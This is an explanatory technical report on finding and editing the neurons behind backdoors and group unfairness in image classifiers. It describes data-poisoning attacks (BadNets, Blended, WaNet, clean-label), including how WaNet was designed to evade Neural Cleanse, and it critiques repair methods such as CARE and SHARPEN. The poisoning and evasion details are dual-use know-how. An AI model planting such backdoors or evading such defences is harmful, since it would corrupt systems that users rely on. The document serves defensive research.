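# Repairing backdoored and unfair image classifiers by editing neurons

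## Backdoors, unfairness and the repair problem

Neural network repair means changing a trained network to remove a known fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour much the same. The networks here are image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Such a classifier may have a backdoor (or trojan), a learned rule that assigns any picture containing a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose. It may also treat groups of people unequally. Localised repair rests on the conjecture that a small number of the network's internal units produce these faults, and that changing only those units will remove them.

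### How a classifier works, and how poisoned images plant a backdoor

A classifier of this type is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, and the first takes the pixel values of the image. A neuron in a dense layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer with incoming activations a, weights W, biases b and non-linear function φ, the outgoing activations are

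φ(W·a + b).

Convolutional layers reuse small blocks of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum at every position, and the grid of results forms one channel. In this report, "neuron" means either one unit of a dense layer or one whole channel, together with its incoming weights. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

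*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) carried out the earliest backdoor attack of this kind on a handwritten digit classifier. The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels and two dense layers with 512 and 10 units, for a total of 570 neurons and roughly 280,000 weights. It classifies 99.5% of digits correctly.

A training algorithm adjusts those weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions on labelled training images are from the labels. The algorithm cannot distinguish a legitimate pattern from a planted one. If a mark in the corner of an image predicts the label, weights that respond to the mark lower the loss.

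The usual demonstration uses a small white square as the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small cluster of bright pixels on digits, and a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs. The white square comes from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced their attack. The attacker picks a target class, such as the digit 4, stamps a 4×4 white square into the bottom right corner of a random portion of the training images, changes the labels of those images to 4, and trains as usual. Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data. Their digit classifier then assigned 99.90% of test images with the trigger to the target class and still classified 98.54% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.88% for a model trained on clean data. A user who checks the model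 on ordinary images will see nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the square.

The same 2017 work also gave the first reason to think that editing neurons might remove a backdoor. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. They multiplied these neurons' incoming weights by 20 and retrained the dense layers to classify Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. If amplifying these neurons strengthens a backdoor, suppressing them should weaken it. But the multiplication also reduced accuracy on clean images from 74.9% to 68.3%, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active on ordinary signs too.

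Three other attacks recur in the tests of repair methods.

- **Blended.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a whole second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the image, so that each pixel becomes α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the overlay, x the original and α the strength of the mixture.
- **WaNet.** The trigger of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image but bends it slightly and smoothly, always in the same way. The attacker here controls the whole training process, and includes images with other, random warps under their correct labels so that only the one warp activates the backdoor.
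- **Clean-label poisoning.** The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct, so that a person who inspects the dataset finds no mislabelled pictures.

Clean-label poisoning is difficult because a network can learn correctly labelled images from their real content, without relying on the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the naive version exceeded 50% success on only one class, even at 25% poisoning. Slightly distorting the poisoned images improved the attack by making their real content harder to learn. Clean-label attacks still need more poisoned images and succeed less often than attacks that change labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Defence papers mostly leave out clean-label attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defence papers and found that BadNets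 and Blended were the most common test cases, so repair has been tested most on the two oldest attacks.

### Three numbers for a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. It should exclude images whose true class is the target, as *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies, because classifying those images correctly is no evidence of a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the repaired model assigns to their true class.

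Suppose a test set holds 1,000 digits, 100 of each, and the target class is 4. Stamping the trigger on everything except the 4s gives 900 triggered images. Before repair, the model assigns 855 of them to class 4, an ASR of 95%. After repair, it assigns only 9 to class 4, an ASR of 1%, but it classifies only 600 of the 900 correctly, a recovered accuracy of 67%. The other 291 are assigned to wrong classes other than 4, and ASR does not count these errors. The attacker can no longer choose the model's answer but can still make it wrong, which may be bad enough if the image is a stop sign.

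### Two ways to be unfair

Group unfairness is a gap between groups of people, where the groups differ in a protected attribute such as gender, age or race. One form of it looks only at predictions. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, the paper behind a repair method called CARE, count a network as fair if, for every prediction l and any two groups A and B,

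|P(Y = l | A) − P(Y = l | B)| ≤ ξ,

where Y is the network's prediction and ξ a small tolerance. Imagine a classifier that accepts or rejects passport photographs. If it accepts 60% of the photographs from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. The tolerance is a matter of choice: the running example in the CARE paper is an income predictor with a gap of 1.30% between women and men, which fails because the example sets ξ at 1%, a threshold that its authors themselves think too strict for real use. SHARPEN, the 2026 method of Sun, Chen and colleagues, replaces the simple difference with a measure of distance between the two groups' whole distributions of predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), but this too ignores whether the predictions are right.

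The other form of unfairness is a gap in how often the model is right, or in how often it makes a particular kind of error. A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other. Suppose 60% of the first group's photographs meet the passport rules but only 45% of the second group's do, perhaps because the second group had worse cameras. A flawless classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but its acceptance rates differ by 0.15, and closing that gap would require it to make errors. Now suppose instead that half of each group's photographs meet the rules and the classifier accepts half of each. It classifies the first group's photographs correctly, but out of every 100 from the second group, it accepts 20 bad ones and rejects 20 good ones. The acceptance rates match, while accuracy is 100% for the first group and 60% for the second. Even when accuracy is equal, the errors may be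 mostly wrongful rejections for one group and mostly wrongful acceptances for the other.

So someone has to choose which fairness gap to close before repairing a classifier, and closing that gap guarantees nothing about the others.

### The repair problem

Write f for the faulty network, f′ for the repaired one, V for the measure of the fault (ASR, or a fairness gap) and Acc for clean accuracy. In the formulation that Sun and colleagues use for SHARPEN, a repair must find new weights such that

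V(f′) ≤ τ and Acc(f′) ≥ Acc(f) − ε,

where τ is the largest tolerable amount of the fault and ε the largest tolerable loss of accuracy. Neither condition is worth much without its partner. A network that calls every image a 7 has an ASR of zero for target class 4, and it is perfectly fair in its prediction rates too. Localised repair adds a restriction of its own: f′ may differ from f only in the weights of a small set of neurons.

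CARE poses the problem a little differently. Sun and colleagues seek a network that satisfies the desired property and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. They measure closeness by the probability that the two networks give different predictions on the same input. In practice they use the difference in accuracy instead, which is convenient but a much weaker measure. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on as many as 10% of images if they err on different ones, even though their difference in accuracy is zero.

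The two inequalities also do not measure recovered accuracy. The repaired digit classifier with its 291 stray images would satisfy them for any τ of 1% or more, provided its clean accuracy stayed high enough. Because V measures only the fault that someone has thought to test, a network can satisfy both conditions and still have a residual backdoor, which is structure that remains after the original trigger has stopped working.

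### What the defender has to work with

The person doing the repair usually did not train the network, but downloaded it or paid somebody else to train it. They have the weights and a modest set of correctly labelled clean images, which Abad and colleagues describe as the standard assumption in the literature. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 32 defences, and most of those that operate on a finished model take only these two inputs. The defender does not have the trigger, the poisoned training images or a clean copy of the same model. Some published methods need more. SHARPEN, for example, finds its suspect neurons in the backdoor case by comparing the faulty network with a clean one.

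The missing trigger is the most awkward gap, because without it the defender cannot compute ASR or see which neurons respond. Trigger inversion tries to estimate the trigger from the model itself. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, introduced this approach, which treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean network classify images of every other digit as a 4 takes a large alteration, whereas changing a few pixels is enough if the network has a backdoor targeting 4. The target class should therefore have an unusually small pattern that causes this misclassification.

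To search for it, they describe a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern Δ holds colours, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that determines how far the pattern overwrites the image. Applied to an image x, the candidate gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so that a pixel with m = 0 keeps its colour and a pixel with m = 1 takes the pattern's. For each class t in turn, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean images,

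ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

The first term is the classification loss with t as the label, and it is small when the model classifies all the altered images as t. The second is the sum of the mask's entries and penalises large triggers. During the search, the method adjusts the weight λ so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the altered images as t. The defender runs the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. A class whose mask is far smaller than the rest, judged by its distance from the median, is the suspected target. This test flagged all six backdoored models in the paper and none of their clean counterparts, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets.

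The recovered trigger rarely matches the attacker's exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern can work better, and that the penalty on the mask removes pixels the attack doesn't need. The recovered mask summed to 12 for the digit classifier, whose real trigger covered 16 pixels, and to 171 for a face model with a 576-pixel trigger. The mismatch was worst in two models whose attackers had designed the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. In these, the recovered patterns appeared in a different part of the image and were roughly a tenth of the real trigger's size or less in one model and about a sixth in the other.

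The search can also fail in less benign ways, by stalling in a poor solution or finding something unrelated to the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a pattern recovered for the class "airplane" that looks like an actual airplane, which a network without a backdoor would also have classified as one. A mask with a pattern is also a natural way to describe a sticker, but not a warp, and Nguyen and Tran built WaNet with this in mind. They report that without the randomly warped training images, the network learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse then easily detected the backdoor.

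How much this matters for repair depends on whether the recovered trigger activates the same neurons as the real one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments it did, but sometimes less strongly. On one of the two models with neuron-targeted triggers, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the recovered trigger and 17.11 with the real one. A repair tuned until it blocks the recovered trigger may therefore not block the real one.

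### Why edit a few neurons

The obvious alternative is to discard the model and train another, and where that is possible it may well be the better course. Often it isn't. Wang and colleagues point to users who hold only the infected model and some validation images, for whom retraining from scratch is out of the question, and to users with an unusual task and no other supplier. Retraining the existing model on additional data is cheaper, but Sun and colleagues, in making the case for CARE, object that it can still be difficult and expensive and that it comes with no guarantee that the unwanted behaviour will be gone. (The same holds for an edit, which is why they check the property again afterwards.)

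Editing only a few neurons should take less data and far less computation, because a few clean images are a better guide when there are fewer weights to set, and the search is smaller. In the digit classifier above, five neurons in the large dense layer have a total of 2,560 incoming weights, under 1% of the classifier's 280,000.

The remaining attraction of editing neurons is that it should do less damage to ordinary recognition, because the weights it leaves alone don't change. This assumes that the neurons behind the fault don't also serve ordinary images. The *Neural Cleanse* experiments gave early evidence of this problem, when an existing method rapidly reduced a traffic-sign model's performance by pruning (switching off) neurons that seemed of little use for normal classification.

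## Finding the neurons responsible for a fault

To choose the few neurons to edit, CARE intervenes on neurons one at a time and measures how the fault changes. Another way is to run images with and without the trigger and note which neurons become active, as Gu and colleagues did with their traffic signs. But the defender usually doesn't have the trigger, and a neuron can respond to it without affecting the prediction, because later layers may not use that neuron's output.

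### Forcing a neuron to a value

CARE treats the network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes. A feed-forward network already has this form, since each neuron is a fixed function of the neurons in the previous layer. The causes of the pixel values lie outside the model. Sun and colleagues allow these causes to affect many pixel values jointly but assume that the pixel values do not cause one another.

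A causal model distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on certain images, and the target score on those images is high. If the images all contain the trigger, other neurons will also be unusually active and could be producing the score. The operation do(x = β) overwrites the activation of neuron x with the value β, whatever the image, and the later layers compute as usual. Any change in the output must come from x. This experiment takes a few lines of code on a network, whereas the same kind of experiment on patients requires a controlled trial.

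For a treatment that a patient either gets (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), the standard measure is the average causal effect,

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)],

where y is the outcome and E denotes an average. Sun and colleagues cannot use this directly, because an activation can take any value in a continuous range and because they want the effect on the fault, not on an output as such. They define the causal attribution of a neuron x as

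E[y | do(x = β)],

where y now measures the fault. To estimate it, they sample inputs according to their distribution, run each one through the network with x held at β, and average the resulting values of y.

For a backdoor, y is the network's score for the target class, and the inputs may be either clean or triggered. For unfairness, the method takes pairs of inputs a and a′ that differ only in the protected attribute and sets

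y = |N(a) − N(a′)|,

where N is the score for the favourable class, such as "high income". CARE computes the attribution for each hidden neuron it analyses, sorts the results and keeps the top 10% of neurons as candidates for repair. The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For the income predictor, which has 139 neurons, the analysis used 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds. A few neurons stood out, among them the eleventh in the third hidden layer and the third in the fifth. Thirteen went forward all the same, because the cut-off is a fixed share of the network and does not depend on where the scores drop.

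Sun and colleagues applied CARE only to the dense layers of the image classifiers, reasoning that convolutional layers tend to extract local features such as edges and textures. But a small white square is also a local feature, and Gu and colleagues found their trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer. CARE can therefore pick neurons that pass on the backdoor's signal, but not the convolutional channels that first detect the square.

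The fairness measure also has two limits that matter for images. First, it requires changing the protected attribute and leaving everything else alone. This is simple in a table of census data, where gender is a column, but with photographs somebody would have to produce a convincing second picture of each person. Second, y measures only the direct influence of the protected attribute, while the group gap that CARE aims to close can also arise through other features. If one group's passport photographs come from worse cameras, a neuron that responds to blur may contribute to the gap in acceptance rates, but y will not measure this if both pictures in each pair are equally sharp.

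### The choice of β

The CARE paper gives no rule for choosing β or for combining scores at several values of β into the single number needed for ranking. The README in its code repository, *sunbingsmu/care*, gives no such rule either and only names the script that runs the analysis.

Related work partly explains how CARE combines its scores for different β values into one number. CARE builds on *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2019), which measures the effect of an input value against a baseline, the average of E[y | do(x = β)] over the possible values of β. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) describes that method as varying β uniformly over a fixed interval. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun et al., 2024), published two years after CARE by the same two lead authors, describes the CARE score as an average over a number of sampled β values. It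 adds that such methods often sample within the range of values the neuron can take. How many values CARE samples, and from what distribution, remains unclear.

The choice of β can reverse the ranking. If we force a neuron that carries the backdoor's signal to a high value, the target score rises and the neuron goes to the top of the list. Forcing the same neuron to zero on triggered images may lower the target score, which would put the neuron at the bottom, below neurons with no effect. Averaging over a range that reaches well above the neuron's usual activation makes a high ranking more likely.

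### Redundant neurons

The choice of inputs matters just as much, as a small example shows. Suppose the target score of a backdoored network is min(1, h2 + h3), where h2 and h3 are the activations of two neurons, each between 0 and 1. On a clean image both are 0, so the score is 0. The trigger sets both to 1, so the score is min(1, 2) = 1. Another neuron, h1, responds to an ordinary pen stroke and does not affect the target score.

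| Intervention | Score on a clean image | Score on a triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| h1 forced to any value | 0 | 1 |
| h2 forced to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 forced to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 and h3 both forced to 0 | 0 | 0 |

On triggered images, h2 appears as uninvolved in the backdoor as h1. Forcing h2 to 0 changes nothing because h3 is enough to trigger the backdoor, and forcing it to 1 changes nothing because it is already 1. Only the joint intervention in the last row shows that h2 and h3 together carry the backdoor. On clean images, intervening on h2 alone works if it increases the neuron's value. Forcing h2 from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. With β spread evenly between 0 and 1, h2 gets an average score of 0.5 on clean images and h1 gets 0, while on triggered images both get 1.

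Testing neurons one at a time can miss redundant ones, depending on the images. Testing them in pairs would help, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and a backdoor could just as easily use three neurons or ten. We have no reason to expect redundancy to be rare, since ordinary training does not penalise a network for learning the same shortcut twice.

Using clean images for the search also has a drawback. Forcing neurons' activations upwards finds every neuron that can produce the target class. If the target is the digit 4, this includes the neurons that recognise real 4s, and editing those would reduce accuracy on clean images of 4s.

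The 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues, whose method is called SODA, deals with a version of this problem. It concerns semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of some images: the attacker labels green cars as frogs, for instance. The defender has only clean images, on which the responsible neurons may be silent. Values of β sampled from the range seen on those images would then hardly move such a neuron. SODA therefore replaces the activation x by x + 1 and scores each neuron by

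|E[y] − E[y | do(x := x + 1)]|,

where y is the output for the class in question. Even a silent neuron receives a push, the method needs only one intervention per neuron, and the absolute value catches effects in either direction.

To check the score, Sun and colleagues labelled a neuron "guilty" if its activation was an outlier on triggered images but not on clean ones, and "benign" in the opposite case. Averaged over 14 backdoored networks, the causal score flagged 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. Influence estimation, a family of methods that measure how a result changes when one component is absent, flagged 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the benign ones. The causal score did better, but the guilty label is based only on activation, so it cannot confirm that these neurons cause anything. The paper's detection test is stronger evidence. SODA identified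 the correct source and target class in all 14 networks, whereas leaving out one neuron at a time did so in only three. Sun and colleagues suspect that the responsible neurons were inactive on clean images, so that leaving them out made little difference. The third row of the table above shows the same case.

The choice of layer also affects how long the analysis takes and whether it detects the backdoor. On one ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer convolutional network), analysing the last dense layer took 51 seconds and detected the backdoor. Analysing an early layer took almost ten hours and detected nothing, and analysing middle layers detected the backdoor in one of two backdoored networks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to early layers capturing low-level features that have less influence on the output.

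### Gradients and Shapley values

Of the alternatives to intervening on every neuron, the gradient ∂y/∂x takes the least computation. It is the rate at which the fault measure y changes when a neuron's activation x changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives this rate for all neurons. In a network whose weights are all known, the gradient is the effect of a very small intervention, and *Neural Network Attributions* notes that it sometimes serves as an approximation of the average causal effect for continuous variables. This makes it hard to accept the objection by Sun and colleagues, in the CARE paper, that gradients reflect statistical correlations and not causes.

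Gradients are limited because they measure only the effect of a very small change to a neuron. In the example, h2 + h3 equals 2 on triggered images, above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either neuron doesn't change the score, and both gradients are 0. On clean images, both gradients are 1. Gradients therefore miss redundant neurons, as single interventions do, and also miss any neuron whose effect appears only after a large change.

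Shapley values handle redundancy better. They come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the winnings when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join. In the example, the winnings are the rise in target score from 0 to 1. Neuron h2 adds 1 if it joins before h3 and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. By the same reasoning, h3 also gets 0.5, while h1 gets 0. Both redundant neurons receive credit, which no single intervention on triggered images could give them.

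The number of orders makes an exact calculation infeasible for real networks. SHARPEN, the 2026 method, uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. It compares the activations on the image under study with reference activations from a pool of ordinary images, replaces each non-linear step by the straight line between the two, and passes the contributions back from the output in a single sweep. For a backdoor, Sun and colleagues do this twice with the same triggered image, once in the faulty network and once in the clean network from before the attack. The score of neuron j is

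|S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|,

where S is the neuron's contribution to the chosen output. SHARPEN averages these differences over each layer, picks the layers with the largest averages, and takes the K highest-scoring neurons within each. In a 16-layer network (VGG16) with a BadNets backdoor, the last two dense layers scored highest, and Sun and colleagues added two late convolutional layers, which had relatively high scores among the convolutional ones. The single sweep makes localisation fast. On VGG16 it took 12 seconds, compared with 34,324 seconds when the same researchers ran CARE.

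The speed matters less than the need for a clean network, though. A defender who had a copy from before the attack could use it instead of the backdoored one. The experiment also makes the comparison unusually easy. Sun and colleagues trained a clean network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then ten more with 10% backdoored images, so a given neuron in one network has an obvious counterpart in the other. Neurons in two separately trained networks would not correspond in this way. The defender must also already know the trigger to make the triggered image.

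A high score doesn't always mean that a neuron has acquired the backdoor. One of the channels that SHARPEN flags as anomalous in VGG16 responded to the main object in the clean network, but much more weakly after the attack. The absolute difference can be large both for neurons that have gained a harmful function and for neurons that have lost a useful one.

### Trigger-activated change

A simpler measure is trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2022. For a neuron h, an image x and a trigger δ,

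TAC(x) = h(x + δ) − h(x),

and the neuron's score is the average over many images. In the example, h2 and h3 both get a TAC of 1, redundancy or no redundancy, because TAC does not look at the output at all. For the same reason, it would give 1 to a further neuron, h4, that the trigger switches on and that all later layers ignore. TAC finds the neurons that respond to the trigger, and causal attribution those that can move the prediction. A backdoor needs neurons that do both.

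Computing TAC requires the real trigger, so it is what researchers call an oracle measure, available in an experiment but not to a defender. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, report that the scores existing defences use in its place often agree poorly with it. They propose to estimate it from clean images, in the last hidden layer only. For each class k, they look for the smallest vector s that, added to the activations of every clean image, makes the final layer assign all of those images to k:

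minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(z + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image,

where z holds the image's activations in that layer and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The class with an unusually small s is the suspected target, and its s stands in for the TAC values.

The method applies the reasoning of Neural Cleanse to activations instead of pixels. This makes the problem convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor solution as trigger inversion can. It also removes the need to describe the trigger as a patch. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Iwahana and colleagues found that the estimated vector correlated strongly with the true TAC. The method cannot locate backdoor neurons in earlier layers, which they accept because the effects of those neurons accumulate in the last hidden layer. This is a good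 argument for counteracting the backdoor in that layer, but it is weaker if the goal is to remove the backdoor at its source.

### Does the choice of neurons matter?

Selecting neurons is worthwhile only if editing them works better than editing others. Sun and colleagues tested this for CARE on three classifiers with BadNets backdoors. They selected the same number of neurons using CARE, using gradients, and at random. For each selection, they searched for better weights using particle swarm search, which tries many candidate settings in parallel. In a fourth variant, the search could change every weight in the network within the same time limit. The table gives the reduction in attack success rate (ASR).

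| Network | Causal attribution | Gradient | Random neurons | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| Digits | 98.7% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
| Fashion items | 99.7% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case except random selection on fashion items, where it fell by 6.3 points.

The difference between causal and random selection is too large to be due to chance, and Sun and colleagues averaged five runs wherever randomness was involved. However, they do not say whether the random neurons came from the same dense layers as the causal ones. If they came from anywhere in the network, part of the advantage may be due to searching late layers, a much simpler rule than causal attribution. The gradient results range from almost nothing to 70%, and three networks are too few to show why. The inputs may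 well have played a role, because gradients behave so differently on clean and triggered images.

The results in the column for all weights are worse than those for the selected neurons because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the wider search had not converged when the time ran out. With unlimited time it could not do worse, since every repair that is possible with the selected neurons is also possible when all weights may change. The comparison is good evidence that localisation makes the search manageable, but it is not evidence that a repair has to be local.

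In the same experiment on the fairness tasks, editing random neurons reduced unfairness by about 74%, averaged over six tests on tabular data, and editing causally selected ones reduced it by 62%. But accuracy fell by only one to two percentage points with causal selection, compared with almost 12 for random neurons and nearly 18 for gradient selection. The search seems able to narrow a gap between groups by editing almost any set of neurons, perhaps because one way to narrow it is to make the predictions worse for everybody. The reason to localise neurons for fairness repairs is therefore to preserve accuracy, whereas for backdoors the choice of neurons determined whether the repair worked at all.

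SHARPEN reports an even starker result from a narrower test. On one 13-layer network with a BadNets backdoor, a search over the top-ranked neurons reduced ASR by 99.1%, compared with 0.5% for random neurons and 0.05% for the lowest-ranked ones. For racial unfairness in the income predictor, the corresponding reductions were 91%, 36% and 17%, so the wrong neurons again had some effect. The backdoor ranking came from a comparison with the clean network, so the 99.1% indicates how useful good localisation would be but is little evidence of how well a defender could localise. In the same backdoored network, the balance of ASR and accuracy was best at K = 20 and declined when more neurons were selected.

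CARE had worked on two other networks, but in SHARPEN's later experiment on VGG16, it spent more than nine hours on localisation and the repair then reduced ASR by less than 2% for each of three attacks. The experiment does not show whether CARE chose the wrong neurons or chose the right ones and then failed to find good weights for them.

A successful edit does not prove that the edited neurons stored the backdoor, because a neuron may be a convenient place to block behaviour that originates elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing in language models, which restores internal activations in a disrupted network to see which of them bring back a correct answer. If tracing found where a fact is stored, edits there should succeed more often. But once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the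 variation in edit success. This finding may not carry over to image classifiers, since a fact stored in a language model is very different from a backdoor triggered by a white square on a digit, and the choice of neurons did matter in the ablations of CARE and SHARPEN. But those two methods search blindly over a few neurons, so they need a good place to intervene, and neither ablation tests where the backdoor is stored.

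Suppose the next layer in the example with h2 and h3 has a neuron that computes min(1, h2 + h3) and passes the result to the target class. Forcing this neuron to 0 on a triggered image lowers the target score from 1 to 0, so it gets a clear causal score, while h2 and h3 get none. Cutting its incoming weights reduces ASR to zero. But h2 and h3 still respond to the trigger as before, and a little further training could reconnect them to the target class.

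## Changing the weights of selected neurons by search

Once a repair method has chosen its neurons, it has to find new weights for them. Training normally does this by following gradients, but attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are calculated by counting images. A very small change to a weight usually moves no image from one class to another, so the gradients of both measures are zero almost everywhere. One option is to train on a smooth loss. CARE and SHARPEN instead test many candidate weights, count the errors each one causes, and use the better candidates to propose new ones.

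### CARE's search

CARE uses particle swarm optimisation. A particle is one complete set of weights for the selected neurons, and the rest of the network stays as it was. To score a particle, CARE puts its weights into the network, classifies images with and without the trigger, and computes

fitness = (1 − α)·fault + α·(1 − accuracy).

For a backdoor, the fault is the ASR. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts. Despite the name, a lower fitness is better. Sun and colleagues used α = 0.2 in their backdoor experiments, which makes one percentage point of ASR count as much as four points of accuracy. Their digit classifier started with an ASR of 98.68% and an accuracy of 99.09%, so its fitness was 0.8 × 0.9868 + 0.2 × 0.0091, or about 0.791. The repair lowered the fitness to 0.003.

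Each particle i has a position x_i, which is its current list of weights, and a velocity v_i, which is the change it makes to them in each round. CARE also records p_i, the best position that particle has found so far, and p_g, the best position that any particle has found. In every round, it updates each particle by

v_i ← ω·v_i + r₁·(p_i − x_i) + r₂·(p_g − x_i)

x_i ← x_i + v_i,

where ω is 0.8 and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The first term keeps the particle moving in its previous direction, and the other two pull it towards its own best position and the swarm's. Take a single weight that is currently 0.50, which is also this particle's best value, while the swarm's best is 0.30. If the velocity is zero and r₂ comes out as 0.3, the new velocity is 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.06 and the weight becomes 0.44. In the next round, the particle keeps 80% of that velocity and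 gets a new pull towards 0.30.

The swarm has 20 particles and runs for at most 100 rounds, so CARE tests up to about 2,000 candidate networks. It stops earlier if a candidate satisfies the property (here, an ASR below the chosen threshold) or if there is no improvement for ten rounds in a row. CARE then compares the candidate's accuracy with the original network's. If accuracy has fallen by more than 3%, CARE returns an error, and the user has to start again with a larger α. Otherwise, it verifies the property once more and returns the repaired network.

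The published description starts every particle at the network's original weights with zero velocity. No particle can ever move from there, because x_i, p_i and p_g are all the same point and both differences are zero. The working code presumably scatters the particles in a way the paper doesn't specify, and the amount of scatter determines how far from the original weights the search can reach.

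Arachne, an earlier method introduced in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), avoids this problem. It also uses a particle swarm, but draws the starting positions at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the existing weights in the same layer. Arachne edits only weights that lead into the output layer. For each one, it calculates how strongly the loss on the misclassified images depends on the weight and how much the weight contributes to the output (the weight times the incoming activation). It keeps the weights that no other candidate beats on both measures.

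Arachne's fitness function, which it maximises, is also more informative than CARE's:

(N_patched + 1)/(L_wrong + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_right + 1).

N_patched is the number of previously misclassified images that the candidate gets right, and N_intact is the number of previously correct images that it still gets right. L_wrong and L_right are the losses on these two sets of images. The losses change even when no image's predicted class changes, so a candidate that brings an image closer to being classified correctly scores better than one that does not. CARE's fitness gives both candidates the same score, so it cannot guide the swarm toward the better one.

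Sohn and colleagues built Arachne for ordinary misclassifications, not backdoors. It reduced the most frequent type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. The later journal version, *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced particle swarm optimization with differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. It keeps the new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace.

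### CARE's results on three small networks

In 2022, Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three classifiers with four to eight layers. The trigger was a 4×4 white square in the bottom right corner, and they chose the target class at random. CARE edited only dense layers.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.08% | 0% | 96.57% | 96.54% | 493 s |
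| Digits (MNIST) | 98.68% | 0% | 99.09% | 98.67% | 541 s |
| Fashion items (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.77% | 0.07% | 91.36% | 91.99% | 492 s |

Each repair took eight or nine minutes on a dual-core computer with 8 GB of memory. Sun and colleagues also compared CARE with NNRepair, which finds new weights for a single layer by solving a system of constraints. Averaged over two other classifiers, for digits and for CIFAR-10, CARE reduced ASR by 99.9% and accuracy by 1.5%, while NNRepair reduced them by 19.3% and 5.9%. CARE clearly outperformed NNRepair, but how much it did against the attacker's backdoor is less clear, for three reasons.

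All the ASR figures in the table, before and after repair, are for the inverted trigger. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the real trigger, so they estimated it with Neural Cleanse and measured ASR by adding this inverted trigger to the test images. An ASR of zero therefore means only that the inverted trigger no longer works. Wang and colleagues found that the real trigger can activate the relevant neurons about twice as strongly as the inverted one.

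The search also seems to have used the same images as the final evaluation. The paper describes the fault in the fitness function as the ASR on "all samples in testing set", and it reports the result on the same set. The swarm had up to 2,000 attempts, so it could find weights that work better on those images than on new ones. This may also explain part of the 0.63-point rise in accuracy on fashion items, because the fitness function also rewards accuracy. Sun and colleagues instead think accuracy suffers little because fixing the backdoor itself improves it.

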